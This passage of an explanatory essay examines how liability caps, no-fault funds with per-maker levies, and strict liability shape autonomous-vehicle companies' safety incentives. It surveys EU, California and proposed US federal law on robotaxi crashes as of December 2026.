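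### Caps, levies and the incentive to improve

The usual objection to a cap is that it makes carelessness cheaper. Suppose the company could prevent one death like this each year by spending $800,000 on better night-time sensors. The sensors would save it $1.2 million a year under negligence and $2 million under strict liability, so it would buy them. Under the cap, they would save only $600,000, so the company would be $200,000 a year better off not preventing the death.

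The American Association for Justice's *Driven to Safety* (2017) argues that strict liability would give manufacturers an incentive to make their vehicles as safe as possible. The association represents trial lawyers, who would benefit from more successful claims, but the logic is sound, because a manufacturer that has to pay even for crashes nobody can yet avoid has a reason to look for ways to avoid them. Abraham and Rabin make a similar argument for their fund.

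A fund preserves this incentive only if each maker's levy depends on its own crashes. If the company had a fifth of the market and the fund charged makers by market share, preventing the man's death would save it only $200,000. Its competitors would save the other $800,000. Abraham and Rabin would therefore use market share only at first, and then base each maker's levy on how often the fund paid out for its cars and how much. The company would then save the full $1 million, so it would buy the sensors. Because the fund would also cover injuries, which are far more common than deaths, one unlucky fatal crash would not dominate the calculation.

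Congress at first taxed some vaccines far more than others, at $4.56 for a dose of DTP and 29 cents for a dose of polio vaccine. Since 1997, the tax has been 75 cents for each disease a dose protects against. Even the original tax varied by type of vaccine and not by maker, so no company could lower its rate by making a safer version than its competitor's.

Under all four laws, a death would still cost the company less than it costs society. If better sensors cost $3 million a year, they would be worth buying at the federal figure of roughly $9 million per death, but the company would lose money by buying them. A government could correct this by charging the company $9 million for each death while paying the family less. But a fleet would then have to be 22.5 times as safe as human drivers before its deaths cost no more than theirs, at $400,000 each. So a law that makes an AV company as careful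 as it should be can also increase the cost advantage of human drivers, who pay much less for each death they cause.

One solution is to charge more for the deaths human drivers cause. The Cato Institute's *Should Automakers Be Responsible for Accidents* proposes making carmakers liable for crashes involving all cars, including those that people drive. If makers paid $2 million for each of the 36,640 deaths in 2025, the cost would be about $73 billion, or 2.2 cents a mile. A motorist who drove 12,000 miles would pay about $264 a year through the price of the car, and might save part of that on insurance. A maker would pay the same for a death whether a person or its software was driving, so a self-driving fleet would only have to be slightly safer than human drivers to have lower costs. Of these proposals, this one does the most to remove the financial penalty on a company that replaces human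 drivers, but carmakers would surely resist being liable for more deaths.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union is moving closer to strict liability. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules. The directive treats software as a product and holds a maker liable for defects that arise through updates the maker controls. The family must still show that the car was defective, but courts can order the maker to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume one after an obvious malfunction, or when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the family has shown that a defect is likely.

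A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the maker presented the product, so a company that advertises its cars as far safer than human drivers may have to meet a higher standard. The directive also ends countries' right to cap a maker's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical products with the same defect. The old rules allowed a cap of €70 million or more, which could have protected a company whose cars all had the same fault. But most EU countries do not award punitive damages, so a European company has less reason to fear a verdict like the one against Tesla.

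California's rules on traffic violations by AVs took effect on 1 July 2026. A police officer who sees a robotaxi break a traffic law can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Wheelfront points out that the notice carries no fine, unlike an ordinary ticket. But the DMV investigates each notice and can restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permit if the company can't fix the problem, The Washington Times (2026) reports. Losing the permit would be a much worse penalty than a traffic fine. The notices could also help a victim's family show that the company knew about a fault before the fatal crash.

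Federal bills would mostly change who regulates AVs, and only one directly addresses liability. A House panel advanced the SELF DRIVE Act by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026, after one of its two sponsors, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her support (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). The bill would set federal safety standards and override state AV laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). According to a summary by PolicyRisk, states could not block the sale of an AV whose maker had the required federal safety case, but they would keep their powers over traffic, registration and insurance. Complying with the federal rules would not protect a company from ordinary lawsuits, so a victim's family could still sue.

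In May, another House committee advanced a transport bill with the first federal framework for self-driving trucks and other commercial vehicles. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) wrote in June that agreement on a wider AV bill remained uncertain.

The *Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act of 2026*, which four House members introduced in August, is the bill that would reduce liability most. It would bar claims that a maker should have built or equipped a vehicle to a higher standard than federal safety rules require. The bill resembles Geistfeld's proposal but lacks his condition that the cars be twice as safe as human drivers.

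The bill's effect on robotaxis would depend on rules that regulators are still writing. Federal standards have traditionally covered equipment such as brakes and airbags, not how a vehicle behaves in traffic. The Trump administration is working on requirements for that behavior in AVs, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). If Congress passed the bill, a company that met those requirements could escape many claims about its software's design, even if the requirements were weak. Families would lose the same claims under demanding requirements, but the cars might be safer.

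### Payment and blame

None of these laws would stop people from blaming a company. Under a no-fault fund, a bereaved family might even learn less about the death, because without a lawsuit the family's lawyers could not demand the company's engineering records and no jury would decide whether the company had done wrong. Investigators and regulators would then have to find out what happened. Abraham and Rabin propose that makers tell buyers about each model's safety record and past levies, which would let the public compare companies but would not explain any particular death.

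Officials would also keep their power to suspend a fleet, even if the company paid every claim on time. Compensation can itself attract criticism, as Cruise's settlement with the injured woman did. People might take a payment from a no-fault fund as proof that the company was to blame, even when another driver caused the crash.
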